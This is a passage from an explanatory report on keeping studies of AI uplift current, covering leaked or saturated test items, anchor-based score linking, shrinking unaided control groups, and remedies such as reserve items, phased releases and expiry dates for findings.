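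Another limit of replaying old conversations is that a replay can test a new model's individual replies but not a whole conversation. A participant's second message reacts to the old model's first answer, so once the new model answers differently, the rest of the transcript no longer applies.

Choosing only situations where the old model failed also exaggerates progress. Suppose two models each answer correctly 70% of the time, with mistakes that fall at random. On the questions the first model got wrong, the second will be right 70% of the time and look far better. To avoid this, a team has to include situations the old model handled well and run both models again on all of them.

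*BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), a benchmark of laboratory planning, gives a similar warning. It gives a model one fixed request, whereas scientists usually go back and forth with a model as results come in, and its simulator can't reproduce every variation in materials and handling. The paper states that the benchmark doesn't directly measure whether models improve results at the bench. It also notes that how often each type of mistake occurs depends on the technique a model uses. A new model may therefore make fewer mistakes of one kind only because it uses a different technique.

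New models don't always give better advice. Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at University College London and Google gave 18 models 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. In most model families, newer releases scored about the same as older ones, and some scored lower. A team that assumes its old result understates the current benefit of AI should check whether newer models give better advice on its own subject.

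People's skill at using a model also changes. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use the same model after a few more years of practice. Most studies measure only current skill, but safety decisions usually depend on later skill, because a model may stay in use for years. A team can get some evidence about later skill by giving part of the AI group several weeks of training.

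### How test items wear out

Test items can stop being useful if they leak, as when participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions online, or if a model becomes able to solve them alone. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio later gave the test to an unreleased OpenAI model, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken it. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, though the scoring may have differed slightly.

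That is about twice the 27.7% that novices with AI scored in Zhang and colleagues' study, so a participant could now roughly double that score just by copying the model's answers.

As items get easier for the AI group, the measured benefit also depends more on the choice of statistic. Suppose the control group stays at 40% while two successive models lift the AI group to 90% and then to 99%:

| | Control group | AI group | Difference | Odds ratio |
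|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 40% | 90% | 50 points | 13.5 |
| Later model | 40% | 99% | 59 points | 148.5 |

The second odds ratio is (0.99 / 0.01) / (0.40 / 0.60) = 148.5. The difference has grown by less than a fifth, but the odds ratio is eleven times the first. A reader who sees only the difference will think that progress has nearly stopped, and one who sees only the odds ratio will think that it has sped up enormously.

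Neither the difference in percentage points nor the odds ratio reliably shows how much better the later model is. The difference had almost no room to grow because it can't exceed 60 points. With 100 people per group, the odds ratio of 148.5 depends on the one person who failed with the later model. Its 95% interval runs from about 20 to 1,100, and one more failure would have reduced the odds ratio to 73.5. That one failure could also be a grading error, if the grader wrongly fails one good answer in a hundred. The score would then stay at 99% however good the model became. Measuring the improvement requires harder items.

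### Linking an old test to a new one

When a team replaces worn items, it can't directly compare scores on the new test with scores on the old one. A volunteer who found seven of twelve errors in a harder new folder may be better at the work than one who found nine in the old folder. To make scores comparable, the team keeps some items, called anchor items, in both versions.

Every Rasch analysis needs a zero point for its scale, and a common choice is the average ability of the people who took the test. Suppose the foundation gives the old test to volunteers without a chatbot in one year, and the new test to different volunteers without a chatbot in the next. Four planted errors appear in both tests, with these estimated difficulties:

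| Anchor item | Old test | New test | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mistake | −1.3 | −1.9 | 0.6 |
| March rent paid twice | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expense claimed twice | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Grant money spent late | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The errors haven't changed, so the second year's volunteers must be better at finding them, by 0.6 units on average. To convert abilities and difficulties to the old scale, the foundation adds this shift:

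value on the old scale = value on the new scale + 0.6

For example, a newly written error with a difficulty of 1.5 on the new scale has a difficulty of 2.1 on the old one. An average first-year volunteer would have an 11% chance of finding it, not the 18% calculated from the unadjusted difficulty. If one anchor had shifted by 2 units while the others shifted by 0.6, the foundation should suspect that the anchor's answer had leaked and leave that anchor out of the calculation.

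The shift has this simple meaning only if the people who answered the anchors had no AI. Suppose the first year's chatbot adds 1.0 to a volunteer's effective ability, and the second year's adds 2.0. On the old scale, the group averages are:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Without chatbot | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| With chatbot | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Chatbot's contribution | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If the foundation had anchor answers only from people with a chatbot, the anchors would look 1.6 units easier in the second year. Test designers normally attribute such a shift to a difference between the two groups of people, so the foundation would subtract it to compare the chatbots fairly. That would remove the 0.6 units that come from better recruits, but also the 1.0 that comes from a better chatbot, so the new model would appear no better than the old one.

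The new chatbot also distorts the link if it helps more on some items than on others. If it adds 3.0 units on the familiar anchors but only 1.0 on the new items, a link through the AI group makes the new items look 2.0 units harder than they are.

### When few unaided people remain

As AI spreads, teams will find it harder to recruit people for the unaided calibration. The most obvious problem is that smaller samples give less precise estimates. If 100 people answered the four anchors without a chatbot in the first year but only 20 did in the second, the estimated shift of 0.6 would be uncertain by about 0.6 in either direction, so the true shift might be zero.

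The people who remain may also be unusual, since those who gain most from AI are often the least willing to give it up, as with the developers METR studied. Even a representative group can lose skills it no longer practices without AI. If the control group's success rate falls from 40% to 30% while the AI group stays at 90%, the difference grows from 50 points to 60 and the odds ratio from 13.5 to 21, even though the model hasn't improved.

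Keeping AI away from the control group already takes some effort. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools with firewalls on both the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in their control group still reported using AI occasionally, though excluding those four didn't change the conclusions. As teams have to block more tools, the control condition becomes less like how people normally work.

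The alternative is to let control participants use whatever tools are normal at the time. One interviewee pointed out to Paskov and colleagues that programmers already had tools that completed their code before AI coding assistants arrived. A normal-tools control group is realistic, but it hides gradual progress, which another interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each year's control group has last year's AI, and success rates rise from 40% to 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Four yearly studies would each report an uplift of 10 points, and none would report the total of 40.

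A team that can run three groups should include both a fixed control group, which uses the tools of a stated past year, and a current control group, which uses today's tools. The fixed control shows the total change since that year, and the current control shows what a new product adds now.

### Ways to keep a measure current

No single remedy deals with everything, and several still depend on people without AI:

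| Remedy | What it keeps current | Needs people without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Harder versions of tasks | The items | Yes, for calibration |
| Reserve items | The items | Yes, but only in advance |
| Phased product releases | The result | No |
| Repeated small studies | The result | Not if they compare two models |
| Self-updating meta-analysis | The summary of published studies | Only in the studies it collects |
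| Expiry dates | How readers use the result | No |

A task generator can easily produce harder versions of a task. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes 156 computer science problems for testing models. In one, a program has to pack irregular blocks into the smallest possible grid, and its score is the share of the grid that the blocks fill. Changing the number of blocks creates a new problem of a different difficulty. Nobody knows the best packing, so there is no answer key to leak, and a better model can usually still score higher.

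The method needs care in a study of people, because the same change may affect the two groups differently. If the foundation expands its ledger from 50 entries to 5,000, unaided volunteers may be unable to finish, while a chatbot that can run code can handle the longer ledger almost as easily. The control group then scores near the minimum while the AI group still scores near the maximum. An odds ratio of 148.5 corresponds to a gap of 5 units on the Rasch scale. Even on an item with a difficulty exactly halfway between the two groups, only 8% of the control group would answer correctly, compared with 92% of the AI group. With a gap that wide, a test needs items of varying difficulty, some suited to people working alone and others to people with AI.

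**Reserve items.** The foundation could write 60 planted errors now, test them all on people without a chatbot while such people are easy to find, and keep 48 of the errors private for later years. The private errors also help to detect leaks. If a new model finds 85% of the published errors but only 70% of private ones that unaided people found equally hard, it has probably had access to some of the published answers. The reserve will eventually run out, though, and errors that were hard for one year's models may all be easy for the next year's.

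**Phased releases.** When a company gives a new model to some users before others, researchers can compare the two groups before and after. Suppose the early users' success rate rises from 60% to 72%, while that of users still waiting rises from 58% to 63%:

effect of the new model = (72 − 60) − (63 − 58) = 7 percentage points

The subtraction removes improvements that both groups share, such as growing experience. It assumes that the groups would otherwise have improved equally. This is plausible if the company chose the early users by server location, but much less so if it chose its most enthusiastic customers.

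**Repeated small studies.** A team with 400 participants can run one study with all of them or four studies with 100 each. If about half of the participants pass, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is 5 percentage points in the large study and 10 in each small one. Averaging the four small studies brings it back to 5, so splitting the sample loses no precision on the average effect. However, the four studies have an 80% chance of detecting a steady rise in uplift only if the rise is very fast, at about 12.5 points per study.

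Repeated studies can also omit the unaided group by comparing each new model with the one before. Multiplying the odds ratios then estimates the latest model's effect relative to working unaided. If the first chatbot tripled the odds of passing and each of its next three successors doubled them, the last one raises the odds 24-fold (3 × 2 × 2 × 2). But errors accumulate, so if each ratio is known to within a factor of 1.8, the product of four is known only to within a factor of about 3.2. The method also requires the previous model to still be available, which is another reason to want snapshots.

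**Self-updating meta-analysis.** *AutoAnalysis*, the review of human-AI experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, reruns on a schedule. In each run, its AI agents look for every article that cites an included paper or is cited by one. Each newly included paper becomes a starting point for the next search. By late October 2026, this search had produced 15,495 records. An early error, such as wrongly rejecting a paper, can affect everything after it.

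A review's average can remain out of date even when new results are added promptly. If 100 new results with an effect of 0.9 were added to the existing 1,955, and every result counted equally, the average would rise only from 0.53 to 0.55. The review also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which adds a further delay. About 93% of the variation between its results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so readers who care about current systems need separate estimates by model and date more than the overall average.

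**Expiry dates.** A team can state in advance when readers should stop relying on a finding. The date should depend on what the team found. A finding that AI gives no dangerous help should expire sooner, because a single better model can overturn it. A finding that AI does help usually lasts longer, at least while the tested model is still available.

A change in the model's score on the items is a useful trigger, since a team can rerun the model for very little money whenever a new version appears. A higher score doesn't prove that people would do better, but it is a good reason to test them again. For the foundation, the notice might read: "We tested this version of the chatbot in March. The result expires at the end of next March, when the developer replaces this version, or when the chatbot alone finds ten of the twelve errors, whichever comes first."
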